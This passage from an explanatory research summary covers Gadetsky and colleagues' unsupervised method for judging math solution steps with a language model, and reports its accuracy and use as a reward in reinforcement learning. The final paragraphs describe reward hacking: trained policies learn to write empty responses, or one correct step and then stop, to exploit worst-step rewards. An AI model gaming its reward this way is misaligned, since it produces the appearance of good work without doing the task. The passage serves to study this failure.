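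Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a form of judging by language model. They add to it by scoring about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and by training a reward model to choose the marks that make the whole group most plausible. On its own, this objective favoured giving every solution the same verdict, such as an error at step 1 or no error anywhere, so they added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the verdicts are of these two kinds.

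After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 58.3 on grade-school problems and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The same model without this training, judging each solution alone, scored 49.8 and 26.6. The solutions came from PRM800K, whose collectors had favoured wrong-answer solutions that a reward model trained on human labels had rated highly. Human judgement therefore had some influence on which solutions the method was given, but not on how it labelled them.

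This method assumes that the language model's probabilities reflect validity, and that consistency across solutions makes them more accurate. If the model gives a low probability to general claims based on two cases, it can reject B regardless of the final answer. If it tends to accept such claims, scoring solutions together could reinforce this error, because marks that repeat the same mistake are also consistent. Gadetsky and colleagues don't report results on flawed positives separately.

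They tested the reward model in reinforcement learning, scoring each solution roughly by its worst step. For the small policy Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on three collections was 47.3 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for training on final answers. A reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions was easier to exploit, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it collapsed within 50 iterations.

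With the general model Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, both reward models eventually failed. Under the one trained on human labels, the policy learned to write empty or nearly empty responses. Under the unsupervised one, the failure came at about the hundredth iteration, when the policy began to write a single sensible step and then stop. This is the best strategy when the reward depends on the worst step and nothing requires an answer. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$, the policy correctly set out the two cases, $2n-7 = 3$ and $2n-7 = -3$, but stopped without solving either.
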